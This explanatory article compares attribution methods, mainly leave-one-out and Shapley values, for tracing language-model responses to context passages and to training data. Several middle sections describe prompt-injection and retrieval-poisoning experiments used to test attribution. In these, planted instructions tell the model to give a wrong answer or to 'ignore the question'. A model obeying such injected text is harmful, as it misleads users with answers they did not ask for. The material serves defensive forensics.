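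API also depends on whether the analyst explains the probability that something happens or the probability that it doesn't. If the analyst explains the probability that the model does *not* give the *Andor* date, which is 1 minus the original probability, LOO and Shapley scores keep their size but change sign. API changes from 0.92 to −0.47, because the interaction between the passages is now positive and API now includes it.

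Chang and colleagues tested API on image classifiers, dividing each image into 400 patches, and on a BERT language model trained to classify film reviews. In one negative review, Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". On images, API concentrated on features such as a red panda's eyes and nose, while Shapley values were more spread out. These examples show that API gives more compact explanations, but such explanations can leave out things the model used. The numerical tests on images added the highest-scoring 30 percent of patches or removed the lowest-scoring 30 percent. API generally did well, but KernelSHAP sometimes scored higher. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because they used gradients to approximate the interactions, which saves many runs of the model but introduces errors.

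## What does each method cost to compute?

The computation needed for a score depends mainly on how many times the analyst has to evaluate v. For 100 inputs, LOO takes 101 evaluations. Exact Shapley values require evaluating v for all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion evaluations per second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

A single evaluation can also take many runs of the model. If the removal rule averages over 50 sampled replacements, LOO for 100 inputs takes about 5,000 runs. When the method is applied to training data, each evaluation requires training a model.

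### Sampling the orderings

Analysts usually estimate Shapley values by permutation sampling, which averages each input's contributions over a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and others with this method for games in general.

Each ordering of 100 inputs takes 99 new evaluations, because the values with no inputs and with all of them are the same every time. One ordering takes about as many evaluations as a full set of LOO scores. The LOO scores are exact, but one ordering gives only one contribution per input, which may be far from that input's average over all orderings. With few evaluations, estimated Shapley values can rank passages less well than LOO does.

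Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled orderings separately for each input, which takes two evaluations per contribution. Chen and colleagues point out that adding all the inputs along the same ordering halves the number of evaluations, because the value after adding one input is also the value before adding the next. The estimates then also add up to the correct total.

The typical error after m orderings is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the input's contributions. In the museum prompt, sentence A contributes between 0.5 and 3.5 depending on the order, and σ is 1.19. The typical error would be 0.12 after 100 random orderings and 0.06 after 400, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

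An analyst rarely knows σ in advance. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give a bound that needs only r, the difference between an input's largest and smallest possible contributions. The error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If r is 1, keeping the error in a single score to at most 0.05 with 95 percent probability takes 738 orderings, or about 73,000 evaluations for 100 inputs. Keeping all 100 scores within that limit at once, with the same probability, takes 1,659 orderings. (Maleki and colleagues describe the error as proportional to r/m, but their formula gives r/√m.) *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared errors across all scores. The number of orderings then grows slightly faster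 than n, and the number of evaluations slightly faster than n².

These bounds allow for the worst case. An input that adds the same amount to every set has a σ of zero, so one ordering gives its exact Shapley value. But its LOO score is the same number, so the analyst gains nothing by sampling.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's regression looks for one score per input such that v(∅) plus the scores of the inputs in S comes as close as possible to v(S). The squared error for each subset of size s has the weight

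(n − 1) / [(number of subsets of size s) × s × (n − s)]

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the scores must match v exactly for both and add up to the correct total. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the best scores under these weights when all subsets are included.

In the museum prompt, the other six subsets all have weight 1/3. For each subset, the table compares how much it raises v above the empty prompt with the sum of its members' Shapley values. The individual Shapley values are 2, 4 and 0.

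| Sentences present | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in v | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Every sum is off by 0.5 or 1, but no other three numbers that add up to 6 have a smaller total squared error.

With 100 inputs, KernelSHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to the weights. About a fifth of the sampled subsets have only one input present or only one missing. Each evaluation helps estimate all the scores. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than the earlier sampling method for similar accuracy.

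In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) argue that drawing subsets in proportion to these weights is only a rule of thumb. Their version makes every subset size from 1 to n − 1 equally likely, and its average error was about half that of the widely used SHAP software. They also prove that roughly n log n evaluations give a fit almost as good as the best possible one. If strong interactions make even the best fit poor, the guaranteed limit on errors in the scores is looser. *Adalina* (2026) shows that for a modified KernelSHAP, the number of evaluations needed for a fixed accuracy grows only in proportion to n.

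The best method also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues compared several on XGBoost models whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. With 10 and 79 features, the most accurate was a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement. With 280 features, methods that sample each feature separately did better, probably because they can stop early on features that hardly matter and use the evaluations on the others. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses a tree-based model to approximate v. With enough samples, its errors were sometimes several orders of magnitude smaller than those of Musco and Witter's method, but this depends on how well the trees fit v.

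### Exact values for trees

Shapley values for a decision tree can be computed without sampling subsets of features. Suppose one branch of a lender's tree gives 10 points to anyone under 25 with an income above 30,000. The applicant is 40 and has a high income, and the baseline is a 20-year-old with a low income. Only the combination of the applicant's income and the baseline's age gets the 10 points. Income therefore contributes 10 if it is added before age and 0 if it is added after, so its Shapley value for this branch is 5. Age contributes 0 if it is added before income and −10 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is −5. The model may have hundreds of other features, but none of them affects the calculation for this branch.

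*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) generalises this. If an endpoint of the tree has the value c, and reaching it takes p features from the applicant and q from the baseline, the Shapley values are

each of the p features: c × (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!

each of the q features: −c × p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

Shapley values are additive, so the algorithm can sum these amounts over all endpoints and all trees. For marginal sampling, it repeats the calculation with many baselines and averages the results. Chen and colleagues note that the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of baselines.

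The result is exact only for a fixed baseline or marginal sampling from the chosen baselines. An earlier algorithm, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), takes time proportional to

number of trees × leaves per tree × depth²

or 230,400 for 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6. When a feature is missing, it follows both branches in proportion to the training examples that went each way. Chen and colleagues describe this as a biased approximation of conditional sampling. It averages over the subsets exactly, but the v that it averages is itself an estimate.

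### Shortcuts for leave-one-out

Even 101 runs of a large language model can take a lot of compute. Doubling the number of sentences in a prompt doubles both the number of runs and the length of each one, so the total compute roughly quadruples. AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, uses three shortcuts.

The first is caching. At each layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to pass information from that token to later ones. These depend only on the text up to and including that token. If the analyst removes sentence 80 of 100, the keys and values for the first 79 sentences stay the same, and the model has to reprocess only the last 20. On average across all the sentences, this saves about half the computation. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the scores changed only by rounding errors.

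The second shortcut first scores whole paragraphs by removing them one at a time. It then scores the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs, using a prompt that contains only those paragraphs. If the original prompt has ten paragraphs of ten equally long sentences and the analyst keeps two paragraphs, the first stage takes ten runs on 90 sentences each and the second takes 20 runs on 19 sentences each. The model processes 1,280 sentences in total instead of 9,900.

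This step assumes that the prompt is nearly additive. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and the sums of their sentence scores, which supports this, but the second stage also assumes that the discarded paragraphs don't interact with the ones kept. If the two *Andor* passages are in different paragraphs and only one paragraph is kept, the passage in it scores 0.92 instead of 0.02. That may be more useful to someone looking for the source of the date, but it is a poor estimate of the LOO score. If both paragraphs are discarded, the analyst finds neither passage. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before computing any scores.

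Even with perfect additivity, a paragraph that contains important sentences can score zero. If one sentence raises the log-probability by 3 and another lowers it by 3, their effects cancel and the paragraph may be discarded.

The third shortcut computes the scores with a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the small "proxy" model computes how probable that response is under each shortened prompt. For responses from Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the proxy's LOO scores and the large model's was 0.94 for a proxy with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. The analyst can also use the proxy only to select candidate sources, then score those with the large model. Ten candidates per prompt from the 8-billion-parameter proxy included 85 percent of the sources with unusually high scores under the large model.

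Combining the shortcuts made LOO more than 300 times faster in some settings. Liu and colleagues checked the results against exact LOO scores from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They measured whether the fast method ranked the sources with unusually high LOO scores near the top, not whether it reproduced the scores. On HotpotQA, they also compared the rankings with passages that people had marked as important. At a speed-up of 300 times, the rankings' agreement with those passages was only 10 percent lower than with exact LOO.

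### Estimating all the scores from random changes

AttriBoT's approximations don't guarantee a particular accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues describe a method that does, provided the model meets a condition they call stability.

This method removes tokens partially. Each token has a removal weight w from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted). Every attention layer, where the model draws on other tokens, multiplies that token's share of attention by 1 − w and then rescales the shares. Setting w = 1 gives the same output as deleting the token and leaving the others in their original positions.

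Because the output changes smoothly with w, it has a Taylor series:

v(N without i) = v(N) + slope for i + second-order term for i + third-order term for i + …

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the slopes for all tokens in one pass. For the later terms, the method computes how the slopes change as all the weights move together in a random direction. Each of these calculations, called a sketch, gives a noisy estimate for every token.

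Stability means that the later terms shrink quickly. For the main theorem, the coefficients of order r, including those for interactions between tokens, must have a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most

α / 4^r

for some constant α. About log₄(1/ε) terms are then enough. With high probability, every estimate is within εα of the true value, and the number of calls to the model is at most proportional to

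√log(1/ε) / ε

This rate comes from dividing the calls between computing exact scores for the noisiest tokens and averaging sketches to estimate the rest. Stability limits the sum of the squared noise levels over the whole prompt, so if the analyst computes the scores of the K noisiest tokens exactly, the noise level of any other token is at most about 1/√K. Averaging m sketches reduces this to 1/√(mK). Keeping all the estimates accurate at once requires a safety factor of about √log(1/ε), so an error of ε needs mK to be about log(1/ε)/ε². The total number of calls, m + K, is smallest when m and K are roughly equal, at about √log(1/ε)/ε each. The total doesn't depend on prompt length because the limit on the sum of squared noise levels is the same for any number of tokens. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many calls, while permutation sampling needs four times as many orderings.

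The proof's constants are large, however. With the numbers of sketches and exact evaluations it uses, achieving an error of 0.01α with 99 percent probability takes about 114,000 calls, so ordinary LOO needs fewer calls for any prompt shorter than about 114,000 tokens. Each sketch also takes more work than an ordinary run. Far fewer sketches may be enough in practice, but the number of calls is independent of prompt length only if α doesn't grow with prompt length.

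Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Any algorithm that guarantees an error of ε for all stable functions needs at least a constant times the smaller of n and √log(1/ε)/ε calls. This holds even if every call returns the output, all the slopes and any number of higher derivatives in one direction. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, whose coefficients form an n-by-n table. The LOO scores are the n diagonal entries, but each call returns only combinations of entries, so too few calls leave at least one diagonal entry too uncertain. The bound applies to algorithms that treat the model as a black box, so one that exploits the model's internal structure might need fewer calls.

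The small test on Llama-3.2-1B used a prompt of 12 short passages, only one of which answered the question. Liaw and colleagues computed that passage's score exactly and estimated the other 11 in 128 trials with eight sketches each. The combined size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier kind of sketch. But the sketches were used only for passages that didn't matter, and a test with 12 passages can't establish what happens to α in a long prompt. The researchers call the experiments a proof of concept and say that computing all 12 scores directly may be faster.

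### What access the savings require

Many of these ways to reduce computation require more access than users of a closed model may have. TreeSHAP needs the trees themselves, AttriBoT's caching needs the model's stored keys and values, and Liaw and colleagues' method needs gradients and control over attention.

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results of earlier queries to choose which passages to keep in the next one, which reduces the number of queries by up to 30 percent. They say the method works with closed models because it needs only token log-probabilities, but some services may not return these for a response that the user supplies. This also affects ordinary LOO, which needs the log-probability of a fixed response under a changed prompt.

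A proxy avoids this problem because it needs only the text of the response, so an open model could score the output of a closed one. Liu and colleagues found that proxies from a different family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 3.1 70B, were somewhat less faithful. Without log-probabilities from the closed model, the user would struggle to check how much accuracy was lost.

For a short answer such as "At nine", the user could instead run each prompt many times and count how often the answer appears. Estimating a probability near one half to within about 3 percentage points takes around 1,000 runs, so LOO for 100 sentences would take about 101,000 runs.

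## Which score finds the right passages in a language model's context?

LOO does badly when several passages in a prompt could each have produced the response, but it does about as well as Shapley values when the prompt has little repetition. The comparison also depends heavily on how researchers decide which passages were the right ones. They use three kinds of test, and the score that does best on one may not do best on another.

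### Three tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the passages that a method ranks highest and measure the effect on the response. The top-k drop is

top-k drop = log-probability of the response with the full context − its log-probability without the k highest-scoring passages

No score can beat LOO at k = 1, but this isn't guaranteed when k is 2 or more, because the passages with the largest separate effects may not have the largest joint effect. To be certain of finding the five most important sentences out of 98, an analyst would have to test about 68 million sets.

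Another test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The analyst draws random subsets of the passages, adds up the scores in each subset, and measures the probability of the response given only that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, so it is 1 if the sums put all the subsets in the right order. Scores computed from random subsets have an advantage on this test, because the subsets leave out half of the context on average, whereas LOO measures the model with almost all of it present.

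The third test measures whether a method recovers passages that the researchers know to be responsible, usually because they planted them. Precision is the share of the reported passages that are responsible, and recall is the share of the responsible passages that the method reports. Some researchers use human labels instead, but people label passages that support an answer, which the model may not have used.

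The earlier game with documents A, B and C shows how the tests can disagree. A and B are copies that add 1 if at least one is present, and C adds 0.3. The LOO scores are 0, 0 and 0.3, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Test | LOO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing the top document | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drop after removing the top two | 0.3 | 1 |
| LDS over all eight subsets | 0.57 | 0.81 |
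| Precision of the top two, if A and B are the responsible documents | 0.5 | 1 |

### LOO against a linear model

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared LOO with ContextCite, their linear model of the effects of random removals. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: news articles to summarise (CNN DailyMail), questions that take several documents to answer (HotpotQA) and questions about a whole Wikipedia article (TyDi QA). Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini generated the responses. Each method scored the context separately for each sentence of a response.

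With only 32 random removals, ContextCite matched or beat LOO on the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5 and on the LDS. At k = 1 it could at best match LOO, which by definition picks the passage whose removal causes the largest drop. Its LDS result is unsurprising because it fits its weights to the same kind of random subsets that the test uses. The results at k = 3 and k = 5 are better evidence that LOO misses something, since neither method has a built-in advantage there.

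How much computation ContextCite saves over LOO depends on the length of the context. The average context had 32 sentences for the news articles, 42 for HotpotQA and 166 for TyDi QA, so LOO needs about 33, 43 and 167 runs. ContextCite uses 32 runs, which is almost as many as LOO needs for a news article but about a fifth as many as it needs for TyDi QA.

This small number of runs is enough because most statements seem to depend on only a handful of sentences. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of runs a sparse linear model needs grows roughly as k log d. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two. This leave-one-out criterion would overlook a sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the context. They expect their linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same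 information, and they suggest testing it on a few random subsets not used to fit it.

The paper also tested KernelSHAP, which picked sentences that were less influential than those ContextCite picked, particularly when the number of removals was small. This is a reason to prefer ContextCite when only a few removals are possible, but it is weak evidence about exact Shapley values, which could not be computed for contexts of this size.

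ContextCite was also good at finding prompt injections. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, it gave the injected text the highest score of any source. Each context contained only one injection, though, so there was no second copy that could mask the effect of removing it.

### Five copies of an instruction

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues made the task harder by inserting the same instruction at five random places in long documents, which averaged between about 10,600 and 18,400 words. The instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. They then divided each document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five most responsible for the model's answer.

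In a second experiment, they added five false texts per question to a database of millions of documents. A search system retrieved 50 texts for each question, and the model answered from those. Both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

They compared LOO with Shapley values estimated from a small sample of orderings and with single-passage scores, which measure how probable the response is when the prompt contains only one passage. Single-passage scores rank passages in the same order as the add-one-first score. The first three datasets in the table had planted instructions, and the last three had false texts.

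| Dataset | Precision, single-passage | Precision, LOO | Precision, Shapley | Seconds, single-passage | Seconds, LOO | Seconds, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 4 | 192 | 456 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 5 | 464 | 1,043 |
| QMSum | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 4 | 182 | 418 |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 2 | 33 | 152 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 2 | 27 | 146 |
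| MS MARCO | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 2 | 19 | 108 |

LOO's results are very poor, but the experiment's design almost guarantees this. Removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others, so the response hardly changes. Single-passage scores suit the design well because each planted text can produce the wrong answer by itself. They are also by far the fastest to compute, since the model reads one passage per run instead of a whole document.

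The Shapley results depend heavily on the number of orderings. If any one of the five planted passages is enough to produce the answer, only the first one added in each ordering gets credit. The chance that a given planted passage never comes first in five orderings is (4/5)⁵, or 33 percent, so five orderings should find about 67 percent of them. Wang and colleagues used five orderings for the planted instructions and measured precision between 68 and 79 percent. With 20 orderings, the same calculation gives 99 percent, and they measured 95, 93 and 98 percent. Shapley's apparent disadvantage in the first three rows was therefore mostly sampling error.

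Increasing the number of orderings from 10 to 20 helped less with the false texts. Precision rose only to 0.89, 0.78 and 0.76, close to the single-passage results, which suggests that some of the false texts had little effect on the model.

One ordering takes about as many runs as a full set of LOO scores, but five orderings took only 2.3 times as long as LOO here because the prompts in an ordering start empty and grow, averaging half the length of the full context. Even so, 20 orderings on NarrativeQA took 71 minutes per response.

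### When no passage is enough alone

The experiment with five copies makes single-passage scores look better than they are. These scores fail on complementary passages, such as the earlier pair about the heights of Alice, Bob and Charlie. If v is 1 with both passages and 0 otherwise, each passage has a single-passage score of 0, a LOO score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2.

Wang and colleagues tested this with attacks that needed two texts. The first said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and the second told the model to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. The model was GPT-4o mini, which doesn't provide the probability of a chosen response, so they measured how closely the words of each new response matched the original. Single-passage scores found only 14 percent of the planted texts, and 36 percent in a similar test with false documents. TracLLM, the method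 Wang and colleagues propose, found 95 and 91 percent.

TracLLM takes the highest of the single-passage, LOO and Shapley scores, and saves time by scoring groups of passages first. It divides the context into groups, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each in half and scores the halves. It repeats this until each group is a single passage. With five planted texts, it was about as accurate as Shapley values from 20 orderings and took one-seventh to one-half as long.

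Wang and colleagues don't report how LOO did by itself on the attacks that needed two texts. LOO should do well there, since removing either text makes the attack fail. When they ran their group search with each of the three scores separately, no score was consistently best.

### Averaging only the largest contributions

TracLLM also changes the Shapley calculation by averaging only the largest 20 percent of each passage's or group's marginal contributions in the sampled orderings. Wang and colleagues argue that the other contributions often contain little information. For example, the passage about Alice and Bob adds nothing when it comes before the one about Bob and Charlie. This halves its Shapley value, even though the model couldn't have answered without it.

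The effect is larger with copies. In 20 orderings, each of five interchangeable passages comes first about four times. Each passage's ordinary average is 0.2, but the average of its four largest contributions is close to 1, so it is much easier to distinguish from an irrelevant passage with a few random fluctuations. The change raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90 on Natural Questions with five false texts, and improved it slightly on MuSiQue.

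This is the opposite of MinShap, which keeps a feature's smallest contribution to find features that nothing else can replace. Someone investigating an attack wants to find every passage that could have caused the response, including those with copies, so the largest contributions are more useful.

The resulting scores no longer add up to the total, and they leave out evidence that a passage sometimes makes the response less likely. Keeping only the largest values also favours passages that scored high by chance in a noisy sample. Wang and colleagues chose 20 percent over 5 percent to make the results more stable.

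### Changing only the rule

Most comparisons change several things at once. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the value function fixed and changed only the scoring method, from LOO to Shapley. They wanted to shorten prompts by discarding sentences that don't help answer the question.

Their v is a small network, not a language model. It has about 3 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Llama 3 8B. It turns each sentence and the question into a vector, adds the vectors up, and converts the sum into one number. The experiment therefore tests whether a rule recovers the sentences that people labelled as relevant, and can't show which sentences caused a language model's response.

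| Dataset | AUC, LOO | AUC, Shapley | Seconds, LOO | Seconds, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.7789 | 0.7835 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| MS MARCO | 0.7726 | 0.7729 | 47.2 | 89.6 |
| MS MARCO, second setting | 0.7175 | 0.7202 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

AUC here is the chance that a relevant sentence ranks above an irrelevant one. Chen and colleagues write that LOO can be "faster and more effective" on these benchmarks, but their figures support only the claim that it is faster. Shapley values had a higher AUC in all three rows, by less than half a percentage point. The near tie is a good result for LOO, because the researchers had trained the network to give relevant sentences higher Shapley values than irrelevant ones, without rewarding good LOO scores.

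They also hid five facts, called needles, in long irrelevant texts and measured how many remained when they kept only the highest-scoring 10, 20 or 30 percent of the sentences.

| Rule | Keep 10% | Keep 20% | Keep 30% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0.431 | 0.749 | 0.874 | 0.685 |
| Shapley, 50 orderings | 0.411 | 0.711 | 0.843 | 0.655 |
| Shapley, 200 orderings | 0.451 | 0.743 | 0.849 | 0.681 |
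| Shapley, 500 orderings | 0.443 | 0.757 | 0.860 | 0.687 |
| Shapley, 1,000 orderings | 0.457 | 0.759 | 0.849 | 0.688 |

On average, Shapley overtook LOO at around 400 orderings. But its lead after 1,000 orderings was only 0.003, and LOO was still better when 30 percent was kept. A tiny network can evaluate 1,000 orderings quickly, but a large language model would need about 97,000 runs for a context of 98 sentences.

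Finding hidden facts may be a poor test of attribution. In easier versions of the test, with one or two hidden facts ("needles"), BM25, a standard keyword search method, found every needle because the needles usually contained words from the question.

### Two facts, each stated twice

Chen and colleagues built another example to show where LOO fails. The question asks for the standard dose of a painkiller under the latest protocol and who issued that protocol. The context has ten sentences, and each fact appears in two of them.

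| Sentence | LOO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| The old manual gives a dose of 5 mg | −1 | −0.8 |
| An update changes the dose to 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg adjustment | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg clause no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four irrelevant sentences | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

LOO can't distinguish the four sentences that contain the answer from the four irrelevant ones. If someone keeps the top three sentences by LOO score, five sentences tie for third place, and three of those are irrelevant.

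Shapley values identify all the useful sentences, but they aren't ideal for shortening the prompt either. The three sentences with the highest Shapley values are the one that cancels the old clause and the two about the dose. This selection omits who issued the protocol. A better selection would replace one of the dose sentences with one about Gu Ning, but finding it requires rescoring the remaining sentences after each choice.

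### Comparisons that also change the value function

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) compare LOO with several Shapley methods in *MaxShapley*, with the aim of paying publishers whose pages an AI search engine uses. They took 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO, each with six sources, and labelled the relevant sources. For LOO and the ordinary Shapley methods, the model answers the question again from each subset of sources, and v is the grade a language model gives the new answer.

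MaxShapley uses a different v. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. The value of a set is then

v(S) = the sum over all key points of (weight of the point) × (the highest rating of any source in S)

This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute, because the sources that reach a given level of support share the credit for that level equally. Suppose three sources have ratings of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 on one point. All three share the first 0.3, the best two share the next 0.4, and the best source gets the last 0.3. The Shapley values are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under LOO, the best source would get 0.3 and the other two nothing, so a publisher could lose its whole payment because a rival covered the same point slightly better.

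Patel and colleagues report that MaxShapley outperformed LOO on all three datasets, agreeing better with both the human labels and the rankings from exact Shapley values. Measuring agreement with exact Shapley rankings favours Shapley methods by definition. MaxShapley and LOO also use different value functions, so MaxShapley's better agreement with the human labels doesn't show that averaging over subsets caused the improvement. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than exact Shapley values computed with the ordinary v. Those two methods use the same averaging rule, so the difference must come from the new value function.

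One reason is that graders can be erratic. Patel and colleagues report two model answers about the writer Connie May Fowler that mean the same thing. The first, based on four relevant sources, got a grade of 0.3, while the second, produced after they added an irrelevant source, got 1.0. If those five sources were the whole context, the irrelevant one would have a LOO score of 0.7. The same difference would add only 0.14 to its Shapley value, because the LOO term has a weight of 1/5. Most of the other experiments avoid this problem by keeping the original response fixed and measuring its probability.

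*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes single tokens, such as a year or a name, and also replaces the language model with something simpler. It stores every token of the context together with a numerical representation of the text before it. For a token in the response, it looks up the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar, and these vote on what the token should be. The value v is 1 if the vote gives the right token and 0 if not. The exact Shapley values of this lookup are fast to compute, and the paper reports accuracy 11 to 23 percent higher than earlier methods on two datasets. But these values explain the lookup, which may use the context differently from the language model, and the reported comparisons don't establish whether LOO would do as well with the same v.

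### Which contexts suit which score

These experiments fit a simple pattern. Suppose v is 1 if the passages present are enough to produce the response and 0 otherwise.

| What the response requires | Single-passage score | LOO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of m passages | 1 | 0 | 1/m |
| All of m passages | 0 | 1 | 1/m |
| Two facts, each stated in two passages | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

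LOO is a good choice for a single article that seldom repeats itself, whether the answer is in one sentence or requires several, but a poor choice for search results. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, so it is unrealistic to assume they are independent.

In the first three rows, an analyst can find the relevant passages without Shapley values by using the higher of each passage's single-passage and LOO scores, which together require about 2n runs. The last row is the strongest case for averaging over subsets, because both of those scores miss every relevant passage. This is probably common when a question needs several facts and a search engine returns overlapping documents. A Shapley estimate based on only a few orderings may still miss a passage. Each of the four relevant passages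 completes the answer in a quarter of the orderings, so the chance that a given one gets no credit is 24 percent after five orderings and 0.3 percent after 20.

Repetition can also mislead someone using LOO to find out what a model already knew. In the study of models with extra training, Trinh and colleagues converted AttriBoT's scores into labels. They set negative scores to zero and divided each score by the total. If a passage's share was at least 1/n, where n is the number of passages, they labelled it as information the model took from the prompt, and otherwise as something the model had learned in training. A new fact that appears in two passages could be mislabelled as learned in training, because each copy lowers the other's score. Removing both copies would show whether the model can answer without them.

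An investigator usually doesn't know how many copies there are. Wang and colleagues suggest removing the five highest-scoring passages, checking whether the model still gives the same response, and repeating the search if it does. They tried this on MuSiQue documents with ten planted instructions. The search stopped after 2.1 rounds on average and found 80 percent of the planted passages. The attack's success rate fell from 79 percent to 1 percent.

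## How do the two compare for training data?

When the inputs are training examples, each evaluation of v requires training a model, so LOO for 1,000 examples takes 1,001 training runs. The effects are also much smaller than for prompts. Deleting one sentence from a prompt can completely change a language model's answer, but a model trained on thousands of examples seldom depends much on any one of them.

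### Small effects and random seeds

Two training runs on the same data can differ because of random choices, such as the starting parameters. A number called the seed determines these choices.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one mislabelled example among 1,000 lowers a network's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points on average, and that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 points, which is 14 times the effect. Averaging k runs with the example and k runs without it reduces this to 0.71/√k. Reducing it to 0.025 points, half the effect, requires k = 800. Scoring all 1,000 examples this way takes about 800,000 training runs.

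Using the same seed every time makes the scores repeatable, but they then measure each example's effect only for that seed. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed needs scores averaged across seeds.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning, estimate LOO without retraining. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, describe them as a first-order approximation. The analyst calculates how the trained parameters would move if the example counted slightly less in training, then extrapolates to removing it entirely. If v is the negative of the model's loss (its error) on a test case, the estimate is

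LOO(i) ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g_i

- n is the number of training examples.
- g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, a list of how fast that loss changes with each parameter of the trained model.
- g_test is the same list for the test case, and ᵀ means that it multiplies the result of the other terms entry by entry, with the products added up.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.
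- λ is a small positive number called the damping, and I is the identity matrix, so λI adds λ to the curvature in every direction.

Removing example i pushes the parameters in the direction g_i. Multiplying this push by the inverse of the curvature gives the parameters' movement, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. Taking the dot product of that movement with g_test gives the change in the test loss.

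The simplest case is a model with one parameter that predicts the average of ten numbers. Suppose the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. Without that number the average is 36/9 = 4, so removing it changes the parameter by −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 and the influence estimate of this change is (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The difference between the estimate and the actual change shrinks as the number of data points grows.

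The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but a neural network's loss is nearly flat in many directions and can curve downwards in others. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse multiplies the push by 1,000. If the curvature is −0.001, it multiplies the push by −1,000, so a tiny change in H reverses the sign. Damping of 0.1 changes both factors to about 10. The estimate is then stable, but it no longer corresponds exactly to retraining.

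The Hessian of a large network is also too big to store, so analysts solve for the product step by step, replace it with a simpler matrix, or keep only a few directions. Even a perfect estimate would have LOO's main weakness, since an example with a near-duplicate would score close to zero.

### Removing several examples at once

Someone may want to know whether a model could have produced a certain image without one artist's work. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses this example to explain why it matters to predict the effect of removing a group. Influence functions add up the separate effects of the artist's pictures, which can be very inaccurate for closely related examples. If any ten of the pictures would have been enough for the model to produce the image, every separate effect may be near zero.

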